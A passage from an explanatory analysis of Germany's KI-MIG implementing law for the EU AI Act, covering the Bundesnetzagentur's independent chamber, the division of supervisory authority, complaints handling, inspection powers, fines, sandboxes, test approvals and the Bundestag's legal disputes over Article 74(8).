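The Bundesregierung based this on the constitution's special rules for the tax administration, and pointed out that a ministry that takes over a case must act independently and impartially as a market surveillance authority. That is hard for a ministry that also supervises the tax office in question. The deadline at least prevents it from blocking a case by not responding, and by then the Bundesnetzagentur will already have gathered the evidence. The Bundestag extended the rule to the VBL, the pension institution for public employees, because the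 finance ministry supervises most of its work.

### How the chamber works

Under § 4, the chamber consists of the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. The president's vote settles a tie, which can arise only if one member is absent or abstains.

The Bundesregierung made the chamber responsible for the whole procedure, not just for deciding finished cases, so that it can open investigations on its own initiative. The agency's employees answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it.

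Under § 4(3), the chamber acts "completely independently". Nobody outside it may influence it directly or indirectly, and its members may not ask for or accept instructions. The digital ministry, which can supervise the agency's other AI work, therefore can't tell the chamber to drop a case against the Federal Police. There was a major dispute in the Bundestag over whether this is enough to meet the EU conditions.

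A body that takes no instructions is also hard to hold to account. The Bundesregierung saw this tension with democratic control, and its remedy was an annual report to the Bundestag. The first report covers 2026 and is due by 31 March 2027. The chamber will have existed for only five months of 2026, so the report may contain little about actual cases.

The most important limit on the chamber is § 4(5), which bars it from reviewing whether the police were entitled to use remote biometric identification in an individual case. If the Federal Police run face recognition on station footage to find a robbery suspect, for example, the AI Act requires them to document the search. The chamber can check that the documentation exists, but according to the Bundesregierung it cannot check whether the search was lawful. It can still examine the software, for instance if the software makes more mistakes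 with darker skin.

The Bundesregierung wanted to avoid contradictory decisions by the chamber and the courts. That is reasonable, but a court normally reviews a search only when someone brings a case, and many people never learn that software compared their face with a suspect's. If the police regularly used face recognition for minor offences, the chamber might see the pattern in the documents but have no power to judge it.

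Before the chamber takes measures against a federal body, § 9(3) also requires it to inform the ministry that supervises the body and allow a reasonable time for comments. The chamber can normally skip the comments if there is an urgent danger, but not when it acts against a law enforcement body. It therefore has to let the interior ministry comment before acting against the Federal Police, even in urgent cases. The ministry cannot veto the measure, but it gets an early warning and can delay the measure a little.

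### Who authorises the testing organisations

§ 3 divides the work before sale much as § 2 divides it afterwards. For products in Annex I Section A, the existing notifying authorities also authorise testing organisations under the AI Act. For medical devices, that authority is the Zentralstelle der Länder für Gesundheitsschutz bei Arzneimitteln und Medizinprodukten (ZLG), a joint office of the Länder, so an organisation that wants to assess the AI in medical scanners applies there.

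The law has a separate clause for cableways because the general rule in § 3(1) would not have worked for them. A Bavarian ministry acts as the notifying authority for the whole country, but legally it does so on loan to the federation, not in its own right. The law therefore leaves the appointment to the Länder.

Biometric systems had no existing notifying authority. § 3(2) gives the task to the market surveillance authority that Germany has to name under the Cyber Resilience Act. Until Germany names it, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) does the work because it is the federal government's central office for information security. The Bundesregierung wrote the rule this way to avoid making the cybersecurity appointment in an AI law.

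The Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, the national accreditation body, assesses whether the organisations that test biometric systems are competent and monitors them afterwards, so neither authority has to examine them by itself. The notifying authority can attach conditions or a time limit to an authorisation and reserve the right to withdraw it.

Biometric systems that law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities want to use are an exception. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Bundesnetzagentur carries it out instead of a private testing organisation, and needs no authorisation from the BSI. The Bundesregierung pointed out that this follows directly from the AI Act. The same agency may therefore approve a face recognition system for the Federal Police and later have to investigate it, and it would be embarrassing for the agency to find an error in its own assessment.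 On the other hand, the agency would know the system well, and a private tester would have a commercial interest in keeping the manufacturer as a customer.

### Coordination without orders

So many authorities are likely to interpret the rules differently, and the Coordination and Competence Centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is supposed to limit these differences. Under § 5, it helps other authorities with complex decisions on request, coordinates their work and encourages uniform answers to legal questions that come up in every field. It also has to regularly involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the Länder.

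But the centre cannot give orders, as the Bundesregierung stated. For example, BaFin might decide that a simple statistical scoring model is an AI system, while a state authority decides that a similar model at a public housing office is not. The centre can bring the two together and explain its own view. If they still disagree, both decisions stand until a court says otherwise. The law does not include the binding procedure that the KI Bundesverband had asked for.

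The Bundestag allowed the centre to offer training and recommendations for inspections without waiting for a request. The Bundestag's committee mentioned awareness of discriminatory AI as a possible subject. The recommendations are not binding, but a small state authority with two or three AI staff would probably use them anyway, so they could make supervision considerably more uniform, although BaFin has less need of them.

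The Bundestag also provided for a federal-state committee on AI, where the authorities can discuss real cases. Its members include the Bundesnetzagentur, BaFin, the state authorities and the media authorities. The finance ministry is not a member, even though it can take over cases about federal tax offices.

§ 9 requires the authorities to cooperate and share findings relevant to each other's work. They must also involve the data protection authorities, the authority for the Cyber Resilience Act and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, when a case falls within their fields. For example, if CV-screening software stores applicants' health data without permission, the Bundesnetzagentur examines whether the system meets the AI Act, but it must involve the data protection authority, which decides whether the company broke data protection law.

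The authorities may exchange personal data and trade secrets if strictly necessary for their tasks, and they can use the information in their own proceedings. BaFin's staff have an additional duty of confidentiality, which continues after they leave. If BaFin passes confidential information to another German authority, that authority's staff have the same duty. A foreign authority can receive the information only if its staff are bound by comparable confidentiality rules.

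The Bundesregierung estimated that cooperation under § 9 would cost about €6.9 million a year, of which the Länder would bear €5.2 million. The estimate is rough and applies to the February bill, but it suggests that dividing supervision would be expensive even before anyone inspects an AI system.

Under § 10, the authority for the Cyber Resilience Act, or the BSI until Germany names one, reports suspected cybersecurity problems in high-risk AI systems to the responsible AI authority. That authority decides whether to act and reports back the result of its examination. The Bundesnetzagentur and the cybersecurity authority write joint standards for these examinations. BaFin writes separate standards for financial companies, but needs the agreement of both.

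The authorities mostly communicate with the rest of the EU through the Bundesnetzagentur. Under § 6, they submit their reports for the EU using the agency's electronic forms, though BaFin can report directly where legal reasons require it. To help companies, the Bundestag also required the agency to publish the other authorities' contact details on its website. The Bundestag's committee suggested a chart of responsibilities, which would make § 2 easier to follow.

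If a problem with an unsafe or non-compliant system extends beyond Germany, § 7 requires the responsible authority to inform the Commission and the other member states through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The institute already passes on such warnings under many other product laws. This is efficient for the product authorities, but it means that the single contact point does not handle all communication with the Commission and the other member states.

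### A complaint that starts in the wrong place

Anyone who has reason to believe that someone has violated the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Because most people won't know which authority to contact, § 8 makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central complaints office, which accepts complaints about any part of the Act and passes them on.

If a private bank's scoring system rejects a woman's loan application and she suspects that it marked her down because of her ethnic origin, the right authority for her complaint is BaFin, not the authority that supervises AI in her state's public offices.

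Once the state authority sees that the case is not its own, it has to send the complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur under § 8(4). It does not have to work out which authority is responsible. The Bundesnetzagentur checks § 2, finds that BaFin supervises credit scoring by banks, and forwards the complaint under § 8(2) to BaFin, which handles the case from then on. The Bundesnetzagentur also has to tell the woman that BaFin is responsible and now has her complaint.

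Because she suspects discrimination, her complaint may also concern a public body that protects fundamental rights under the AI Act. If so, the Bundesnetzagentur has to send it to that body as well as to BaFin. The duty in § 8 to inform her covers only the transfer to BaFin, so she might not hear about the other one.

She could have saved a step by writing to the Bundesnetzagentur, or two by writing to BaFin. BaFin would then have kept the complaint and sent a copy to the Bundesnetzagentur. The federal government wanted that agency to have an overview of all complaints, which could help it notice when many people in different places have trouble with the same software.

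If the complaint had been about a state university, the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to find the right authority in that state. Each state can name a single contact for such cases, and the Bundestag gave the media authorities the same option.

The consumer organisation vzbv had asked for people to be able to keep communicating through the Bundesnetzagentur's portal after another authority takes over, so that they are not sent back and forth. The law does not guarantee this, so the woman could still have to deal with BaFin separately. It does require the agency's complaints system to be easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly, and the Bundestag's committee wanted these standards to apply to forwarding as well.

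§ 8 also sets no deadline for forwarding or answering a complaint. Under the AI Act, BaFin would have to take her complaint into account in its market surveillance, but it would not have to reconsider her loan. The complaint could lead BaFin to examine the bank's system, which might help later applicants more than it helps her.

The forwarding duty in § 8(4) applies only to market surveillance authorities. Many people who distrust an AI system will probably go first to a data protection authority, because they already know it. The KI-MIG does not require that authority to forward their complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur unless the authority also has a role under § 2.

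## Powers, fines and help for companies

Once a complaint reaches the right authority, its staff have to find out what the AI system does. § 11 of the KI-MIG, in the version the Bundesrat let pass, gives all market surveillance authorities the same basic powers for this. Most of them come from Article 14 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, and a few from the AI Act itself.

If applicants complained that a private firm's CV-screening software marks down older people, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably start by demanding the provider's technical documentation. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act also entitles the agency to see the data used to train and test the software. It can demand the source code only if other tests were not enough to judge the system.

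If the answers are unconvincing, the agency's staff can inspect the provider without notice, enter its business premises and collect evidence. They can also obtain the product under a false name and take it apart to see how it works.

Under § 11(2), an authority can carry out inspections and product tests remotely through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. This is probably the most useful power for checking software. The Bundesnetzagentur could send a CV-scoring system several thousand invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores. It would learn far more this way than by visiting an office. The AI Act allows remote checks only "as appropriate", and the Bundesregierung wanted to remove any doubt that German authorities can use them.

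Authorities can also bring in outside experts, especially for technical work. A consultancy could run the test with the invented CVs, but the Bundesnetzagentur would still have to decide whether the result shows a violation.

All of this works only if the provider's documents still exist. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep them for ten years after the system goes on the market, and many AI start-ups will not last that long. Under § 18, the duty passes to the person who winds up the company, or to the administrator if it is insolvent.

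If the software violates the AI Act, the authority first tells the company to correct it. For a system that poses a risk, the Act allows at most 15 working days for this. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system, or order its withdrawal from the market. According to the Bundesregierung, a system that falls under one of the Act's bans must leave the market immediately.

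However, the authority can enforce only the AI Act. The German government pointed out that these powers do not extend to the official decisions of the supervised bodies. For example, the chamber could presumably stop an asylum office from using faulty software, but it could not grant anyone asylum.

### Limits on inspections

Inspectors may enter premises only during normal business hours, unless they need to prevent an urgent danger to public safety. The limit exists because the constitution's protection of the home also covers offices and workshops. The limit does not apply to remote tests, so the authority can run them at night.

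Public bodies have additional protection under § 11(5). An authority normally may not collect data from them if this would expose confidential sources, such as police informants, or classified material. It may still collect such data in an individual case if it needs the data for its work, but must then take special precautions to keep it confidential.

That exception is broad, because an authority could say it needs the data in almost any investigation. The Bundesregierung intended a narrower exception and gave concrete signs of a particularly serious violation as an example. The law does not specify who decides when the two sides disagree, so a dispute could take a long time if, for example, the Federal Police refused to show the chamber how an AI system processes information from informants.

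Tax secrecy is a smaller obstacle. Under § 11(6), a tax office has to hand over protected data promptly if the market surveillance authority explains why it needs the data. Without this rule, the Bundesnetzagentur could hardly examine a tax office's risk model, because the model uses taxpayers' files.

### When an appeal stops an order

Under general German administrative law, a company that appeals against an order usually does not have to obey it until the appeal is decided. Under § 11(7), however, orders from BaFin and orders about AI in medical devices and radio equipment take effect immediately, even if the company appeals.

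The Bundesregierung justified the BaFin rule by citing the public's sensitivity to problems in financial markets. For medical devices and radio equipment, appeals already lack this effect under product law, and the government did not want two orders about the same device to follow different rules.

Oddly, a Bundesnetzagentur order about the AI in a wireless router takes effect immediately, while the provider of CV-screening software can normally keep selling during an appeal. The agency can order immediate enforcement in individual cases, but it must give reasons, and the company can ask a court to lift the order. Surprisingly, the law doesn't automatically give immediate effect to orders against banned practices, where delay is hardest to defend.

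A bank must reimburse BaFin for inspecting its AI, including the cost of outside experts, and a levy on the financial sector covers the rest of BaFin's AI costs. The KI-MIG has no comparable rule for companies that the Bundesnetzagentur inspects.

DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, objected to this levy in its *Stellungnahme Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It rightly pointed out that the levy contradicts the government's claim that the law costs businesses nothing, and asked for a possible cap during the first years. But according to the government's bill, BaFin's market surveillance of AI would cost only about €2.1 million a year, which is very little for the whole financial sector. A small firm would notice the charge for its own inspection much more than the levy.

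### Two levels of fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the large fines. The maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies.

Member states have to provide penalties for the duties in the Act that Article 99 does not cover. In Germany, § 15 of the KI-MIG sets these penalties, with a maximum of €50,000. The table compares a company with a turnover of €1 billion and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million.

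| Violation | Rule | Maximum, €1 billion turnover | Maximum, €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €700,000 |
| Breach of the main duties for high-risk systems, or of the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €300,000 |
| False or misleading information in reply to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €100,000 |
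| No fundamental rights impact assessment | €50,000 (§ 15) | €50,000 | €50,000 |

For the large company, 7 percent of turnover is €70 million, which is the maximum fine because it is more than €35 million. For the small firm, the maximum is €700,000, because the lower of the two amounts applies. The rule is hardest on companies in between. A firm with a turnover of €200 million that is too big for the small-firm rule could be fined up to €35 million, or 17.5 percent of its turnover. When setting the actual fine, an authority has to consider how serious the violation was and whether the company acted intentionally.

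A fundamental rights impact assessment is a written analysis that some users of high-risk AI systems have to make before they start using them. It describes who the system could harm and what the user would do about it. For example, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers has to make one. If a bank with a turnover of €1 billion deliberately skipped it, the maximum fine would be €50,000, or 0.005 percent of its turnover. If the bank was only negligent, the maximum would be €25,000, because the general German law on regulatory offences halves the maximum for negligence.

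The same general law, however, allows an authority to exceed the €50,000 limit to take away the profit from a violation. That will rarely matter for a missing assessment, since the bank saves little more than the cost of writing it.

§ 15 also covers the right to an explanation. If the woman whose loan application was rejected by an AI system asks the bank how the system influenced the decision, and the bank refuses to tell her, BaFin can fine the bank up to €50,000. But § 15(2) does not mention negligence, so under the general law only intentional refusals can be fined, and a bank that lost her request would probably not be fined.

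The two levels of fines overlap awkwardly when an authority asks for documents. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €10 million for sending false documents, while § 15 sets the maximum for sending none at €50,000. However, the authority could probably treat a refusal as a breach of the provider's duty to prove that its system complies, which carries the higher fines.

Each market surveillance authority imposes the fines in its own field. If a case goes to court, the public prosecutor normally takes over, but can drop a case under Article 99 only with the authority's consent. The federal government intended this rule to protect the independence of market surveillance.

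The KI-MIG has no special rule on which court hears objections to fines, so they go to a single judge at a local court. In data protection cases, objections to fines above €100,000 go to a regional court. A local judge in Bonn could therefore have to rule on a €70 million fine from the Bundesnetzagentur, which seems like an oversight.

The DIHK asked authorities to consider warning a company before fining it for the first time. They can already do so, because German law lets them decide whether to pursue a regulatory offence. The DIHK also wanted no fines until companies have the necessary guidance. This would be fair to small firms, but delays in issuing guidance in Brussels or Bonn would then suspend the penalties for duties that already apply.

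### Public bodies pay no fines

§ 17(2) bars authorities from fining federal or Länder public bodies, whether under Article 99 or § 15. German data protection law contains a similar exemption.

There are good reasons not to fine public bodies. A fine on a ministry moves taxpayers' money from one public budget to another, and a fine on a school leaves less money for its pupils. Public bodies also do not profit from breaking the rules, as companies might, and the ministries above them can order them to stop.

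However, exempting public bodies from fines is harder to defend for the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, which applies mainly to public bodies and private firms that provide public services. Most of those with this duty therefore cannot be fined in Germany for ignoring it. A private university that skips the assessment risks a €50,000 fine, but a state university using the same admissions software does not.

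An authority can still order a public body to comply. However, German law generally does not allow authorities to impose coercive payments on each other unless a statute provides for it, and the KI-MIG does not. If a federal office ignored an order from the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency would mostly have to rely on the responsible ministry. That may work better when an embarrassing case has been in the newspapers than when few people know about it.

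Braun and colleagues at the Weizenbaum Institute doubted that EU law permits a complete exemption. A low maximum for public bodies, such as the €50,000 in § 15, would have avoided this legal risk without seriously harming their budgets.

Savings banks are again a difficult case. Data protection law treats many public companies that compete on the market as private ones, but § 17(2) cites only the general definitions of public bodies. A savings bank could therefore argue that BaFin may not fine it, even though BaFin could fine a private bank. The Bundestag probably did not intend this.

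### An offence with a fixed date

§ 15 applies to violations of the AI Act "as worded on 13 June 2024", the date of the original regulation. The rules on Article 99 fines in §§ 16 and 17 have no such date. The Bundesregierung did not explain the difference, but the reason is probably constitutional.

The Basic Law requires a statute to define an offence before anyone commits it, and this also applies to regulatory fines. If § 15 referred to whatever version of the AI Act is current, the EU could change a German offence without a vote in the Bundestag. Fixing the version by date prevents this and makes clear to companies which text applies. The Article 99 fines don't raise this problem because the EU itself defined those violations.

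The date was already outdated when the law took effect on 29 July 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI had changed the AI Act two days earlier (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

Such changes automatically apply to the Article 99 fines. The EU's new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The responsible German authority can therefore impose fines in the highest category for violations on or after that date, even though the KI-MIG does not mention these bans.

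An amendment has less effect on § 15. If the EU required banks to include something new in their impact assessments, a German authority could not fine them for leaving it out until the Bundestag updated the date.

In the AI Act's 2024 wording, most high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026, but the current Act postpones those for Annex III to 2 December 2027. Read literally, § 15 would allow a fine against an insurer that skipped its assessment in autumn 2026, before EU law required one. Such a fine would almost certainly fail in court, because a German authority cannot punish a company for ignoring an EU duty that does not yet apply.

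### Advice, and who pays for it

The KI-MIG also tasks the Bundesnetzagentur with helping people follow the rules. Under § 12, it provides general information, runs training, organises studies and events, and works on technical standards. The agency's AI service desk now has a legal basis. Small companies and start-ups are the main audience.

Besides getting general information, public bodies can ask the Bundesnetzagentur whether a program counts as an AI system, or whether its use makes it high-risk under Annex III. For example, a city's housing office might ask about a formula that ranks applicants for flats. The answer is not binding, but the agency must publish its main reasons so that others with similar systems can use them.

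Before the housing office can ask the Bundesnetzagentur, however, the responsible federal or state ministry must sign an agreement with the agency and cover the cost, including the extra posts. This protects the agency's small staff from too many requests, but ministries with little money may never sign.

The advice is also less useful to the Länder than to federal offices, because the Bundesnetzagentur does not supervise state bodies. For a fee, it could advise the housing office that its formula is not an AI system, but that advice binds no one, and the state's own authority could later disagree.

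The DIHK welcomed this advice but wanted companies to have it too. It argued that the government evidently considers individual advice necessary, yet denies it to the businesses that face fines. This is a fair point, especially for small firms that cannot afford a specialist lawyer. But companies vastly outnumber public bodies, so the agency would need many more staff to answer them all. The DIHK also worried that the published reasons could reveal the trade secrets of companies that supply software to public offices.

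In a resolution accompanying the law, the Bundestag asked for regular reviews of how efficient, effective and practical the Bundesnetzagentur's advice is. The agency is to develop indicators for these reviews, but only within the available budget.

### The regulatory sandbox

§ 13 requires the Bundesnetzagentur to set up and run at least one regulatory sandbox, and other competent authorities can open their own. A company and the authority agree on a plan, and the company develops and tests its system under supervision before selling it. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it does not face fines under the AI Act for violations during the test, but it remains liable for any damage to other people.

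The KI Bundesverband sees the sandbox as the main opportunity for small companies without a legal department to develop AI lawfully under real conditions. The sandbox is also attractive because the AI Act allows projects in the public interest to use personal data there that was collected for another purpose, under strict conditions. For instance, developers could use a hospital's old patient records to build a system that detects a disease earlier.

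The data protection authority decides whether such a project meets the conditions and has the final say on the data protection part of the guidance for participants. A separate amendment to the Social Code clarifies that these EU rules also apply to social data, such as welfare office records.

EU law gives small companies and start-ups priority access. § 13(3) extends this to universities, research institutes and their spin-offs if they have a seat or branch in the EU and their project helps bring an AI system to market, which excludes pure research.

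The DIHK feared that small companies would lose sandbox places to universities unless the number of places also grew. Whether this happens depends mostly on the sandbox's capacity, which the law does not set. If it can take only ten projects at a time, giving priority to so many groups will not help any of them much. The digital ministry can set the selection criteria, costs and procedure by regulation without the Bundesrat's consent, or leave this to the Bundesnetzagentur.

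The DIHK also wanted sandbox applications to count as approved if the agency does not answer in time. This would be difficult to apply, because the agency has to agree on a plan with the company and supervise each project, and it cannot do either without responding.

### Approval after 30 days of silence

For tests in real conditions outside the sandbox, § 14 of the KI-MIG requires the responsible market surveillance authority to approve a company's plan if the test meets the conditions in the AI Act. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved.

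If a plan to test software for ranking job applicants reaches the Bundesnetzagentur on Wednesday, 1 March 2028, the 30 days begin the next day and end on Friday, 31 March. If the company has heard nothing by then, it can start testing on 1 April.

Business groups like the rule. KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) presents it to start-ups as a practical benefit of the law, and the DIHK expects it to speed up innovation. A start-up with money for only a few more months cannot wait half a year for a reply. The rule also puts pressure on the authority to read the plan.

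Braun and colleagues objected to letting a test that may endanger people's rights start if the authority doesn't respond by the deadline. The danger is greatest at authorities with few staff, which are the most likely to miss the deadline. A state authority with two AI specialists could easily miss it during the summer holidays.

The other safeguards still apply if the authority stays silent. The AI Act normally limits a test to six months, with one possible extension, and requires the company to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants usually have to give informed consent and can withdraw it at any time. The authority can also inspect a running test and stop it. In the example, an applicant whom the software ranked last would have to know about the test, and the employer would have to be able to disregard the ranking.

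These safeguards are weaker in policing. If asking for consent would make a test impossible, the police can run it without consent, provided that it does not harm the people involved and the police delete those people's data afterwards. People who do not know about a test cannot object to it, so approval by silence is much harder to justify there. The Bundestag could have excluded such tests from the 30-day rule but did not.

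The Bundestag instead extended the rule to products in Annex I Section A, such as toys and medical devices, because the Digital Omnibus had opened this kind of testing to them. The government's bill had covered only systems in Annex III. A faulty test of a Section A product can physically injure people. The manufacturer of a medical device would still need any separate approval that medical device law requires for a clinical study.

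§ 14 also leaves unclear what counts as an answer. It requires only a reply within 30 days, not a decision. If the Bundesnetzagentur asked for more documents on day 29, the company would have received an answer and probably could not start. This would protect the public when a plan is incomplete, but an overworked authority could also use such requests to gain time.

### Protection for whistleblowers

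Outsiders often cannot tell whether a provider has followed the AI Act. An employee may know, for example, that the company invented its test results, but she could lose her job for reporting it. Article 2 of the implementing law therefore extends Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act to cover violations of the AI Act, as EU law requires. Employers may not dismiss or otherwise punish staff who report such violations under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

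Some of these reports would already have been protected before the amendment, for instance if the employer had also committed a crime or broken data protection law. The amendment matters most for violations that only the AI Act covers, such as false documentation for a high-risk system.

However, the employee's protection may depend on where she reports. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports to the company's own reporting office or to certain external ones, mainly at the Federal Office of Justice and, for financial matters, at BaFin. The Bundesnetzagentur's complaints office for AI is not one of them, so if she reports there first, she may not have the same protection against dismissal.

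## The Bundestag: hearing, objections and changes, March to June 2026

Most of these rules were already in the bill when the Bundestag first debated it on 20 March 2026. In *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, digital minister Wildberger (2026) told members about a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the United States was faster and easier to apply. The KI-MIG could do little about that, because the founder's duties come from the AI Act and would be the same under any German supervisor. She would, however, know which office to ask about them.

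The Bundestag sent the bill to its digital committee, which led the work, and to five other committees. The digital committee held a public hearing on the next working day, 23 March, with witnesses the parliamentary groups had proposed, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026).

Three of the ten witnesses headed federal authorities. Klaus Müller, president of the Bundesnetzagentur, would chair the new AI market surveillance chamber. Several critics wanted the office of Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, to do the chamber's job instead. The third was Claudia Plattner, head of the BSI.

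The most favourable written statement was the BSI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2026). The office called its cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur the core of the bill and welcomed its new task of authorising organisations that test biometric systems. It mainly wanted supervision under the KI-MIG and the Cyber Resilience Act to fit together smoothly.

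### How to keep so many authorities consistent

The business witnesses did not object to the Bundesnetzagentur as the main supervisor, but they worried about all the other supervisors. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf KI-MIG*, written for Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, Pawelczyk (2026) considered state authorities' supervision of state bodies probably the most critical change in the bill. The bill left it to state law to name those authorities, so a supplier could not yet find out which ones it would have to deal with.

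In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) expected more than a hundred German authorities to have AI tasks, while Spain and Poland had each named a single central authority. Fetic works at the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit that helps organisations use AI. Her number is plausible even though Germany has only 16 states, because some of the offices that inspect products, such as the trade inspectorates, are organised by district, so one state can have several.

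Kilian (2026), the KI Bundesverband's witness, pointed out in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* that a company can face conflicting demands even if it formally answers to only one authority. If one state's supervisor expects schools to document their use of a learning program in one way and another state's supervisor expects another, the company has to build a product that satisfies both. About 400 companies in Germany develop technology for the public sector, and many of them are too small to manage this easily. Kilian had similar doubts about the media authorities, which in his view had not visibly built up technical knowledge of AI.

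The witnesses proposed different remedies. Pawelczyk preferred a uniform national solution compatible with the constitution, but did not describe one. Failing that, he wanted one lead authority for companies active in several sectors, and a formal way to settle overlaps before anyone takes enforcement action. Fetic thought it would have been better to concentrate supervision in one or a few offices, but that this would have meant considering a treaty with the Länder. For the existing bill, she suggested a formal consensus procedure run by the Bundesnetzagentur. The legal scholar Botta (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, pointed to the GDPR's consistency mechanism, under which a European board of data protection authorities can settle disputes with binding decisions.

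Under Kilian's own "comply or explain" proposal, the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur would publish an interpretation, and any state authority that departed from it would have to give its reasons publicly and notify the centre. This is probably the most practical of the four ideas, because the state keeps the final decision, which avoids the constitutional problem of federal orders to state authorities. Suppliers could still get different answers in different states, but authorities would probably deviate less often if they had to defend their reasons in public, and suppliers would at least learn about the differences early.

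Kilian also cited Germany's data protection authorities as evidence that voluntary coordination is not enough. They have coordinated for years in a joint conference without binding procedures, and he argued that this has often failed to prevent different practices.

Pawelczyk thought German authorities tend to interpret EU law more strictly than others, especially in data protection. He wanted the statute to commit German authorities to aligning their inspections with those of other member states.

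### What Article 74(8) requires for police and migration

The most serious legal dispute was about who may supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes. For these fields, and for biometric systems used in them, Article 74(8) of the AI Act lets member states designate either the data protection authorities or "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions". Those conditions are in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU law on data protection in policing and criminal justice.

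Those articles require much more than freedom from instructions. The table compares their main conditions with the chamber and with the office of the federal data protection commissioner.

| Condition in the directive | AI market surveillance chamber | Federal data protection commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions or outside influence | Yes, under § 4(3) | Yes |
| Appointment by parliament, government, head of state or an independent body | Yes, the government decides and the Federal President appoints | Yes, the Bundestag elects the commissioner |
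| Separate, public annual budget | No | Yes, its own section of the federal budget |
| Members qualified in data protection, under rules set by law | No such rule | Yes |
| Own staff, answering only to the members | Partly, because it borrows the agency's staff | Yes |

The data protection authorities' claim to AI supervision was strongest here, because the AI Act names them. But the article gives equal standing to a second option, and a member state may choose another authority if it meets the conditions. *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki 2026) therefore goes too far in reading the article as making data protection authorities the normal choice. Sombetzki wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that studies automated decisions. Braun and colleagues argued more carefully that the example of data protection authorities shows what kind of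 body EU legislators had in mind, one that specialises in fundamental rights.

There were also practical reasons for giving the data protection authorities this work. AI systems in these fields process data about suspects, asylum seekers and defendants, and the federal commissioner already checks how federal police forces handle such data. Botta concluded that the data protection authorities are closer to the subject and already independent enough.

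The main practical difficulty is supervising the companies that sell these systems. The federal commissioner mostly supervises federal bodies, while most private companies answer to the data protection authorities of the Länder. For a company that sells face recognition to the Federal Police, the Bundestag would have had to either give the commissioner new powers or have different authorities supervise the seller and the user. This is a fairly small problem, because the Bundestag was already writing a law about supervisory powers.

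### The objection to the chamber's members

Sombetzki objected to how the chamber's members, the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents, are appointed. The agency's advisory council proposes candidates, but the final decision lies with the federal government, which is also responsible for the federal bodies that the chamber supervises. She also doubted the members' expertise, noting that one vice-president was responsible only for energy but would have a full vote on police software.

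The first objection is politically understandable but legally weak, because the directive explicitly allows governments to appoint members. The second is stronger, because the directive requires members to be qualified and the KI-MIG has no provision to ensure that they are.

Using the same people for both jobs also creates a conflict of interest. The president leads the agency under ministries that can supervise much of its work, but must ignore any hint from those ministries when chairing the chamber. A president who needs the government's support for the agency's budget might hesitate to rule against the Federal Police, even without being instructed to. The directive forbids members to have any other occupation that is incompatible with their duties, but it is unclear whether leading the agency counts as incompatible.

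Botta made the fullest legal case against the chamber, using a three-step test. The chamber must pass every step to be lawful.

First, it must be an authority, not just a unit within one. Botta thought it was probably only a unit, because the agency's leadership runs it and its office and equipment belong to the agency. The government relied on its argument from the earlier drafts that freedom from instructions is enough. Kilian also defended the design, because it avoids the cost of a new authority.

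The chamber can open cases and decide them alone, which matters most to the people and companies concerned. But the directive sets conditions on staff and budget that are easier to understand if it assumes a separate organisation, so a court could decide either way.

The second step is to determine whether Article 74(8) allows a country to create a new body for this purpose. Botta read the German wording as referring to an authority that a country has already designated under the directive. On that reading, the second option would exist mainly for countries that have separate data protection authorities for the police. He admitted that other language versions are more open. The English text does not require the other authority to exist already, so this is the weakest part of his case.

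At the third step, the chamber has to meet the directive's conditions, and its lack of a separate budget and of qualification requirements is hard to defend. The government could reply that the directive allows an authority's budget to be part of the overall state budget, and that the Bundesnetzagentur's budget is public. However, a budget mixed with the agency's spending on electricity grids and telephone numbers is hardly separate. The lack of qualification requirements is even harder to defend, because an individual president may know a great deal about data protection, but the directive requires the qualifications to be set out in law.

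Botta therefore considered the chamber contrary to EU law, and on the third step he is very likely right. But it does not follow that the data protection authorities must take over. The Bundestag could have added a separate budget line for the chamber and a rule on its members' qualifications. It already had a model for such a rule in the same agency, where the head of the Digital Services Coordinator must by law have suitable qualifications and experience. These two changes would have removed the clearest violations and left only the more doubtful question of whether the chamber is an authority.

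The dispute could lead the Commission to open infringement proceedings, and a company that receives an order from the chamber could argue in court that the chamber had no right to issue it. That might delay the cases in which people most need protection.

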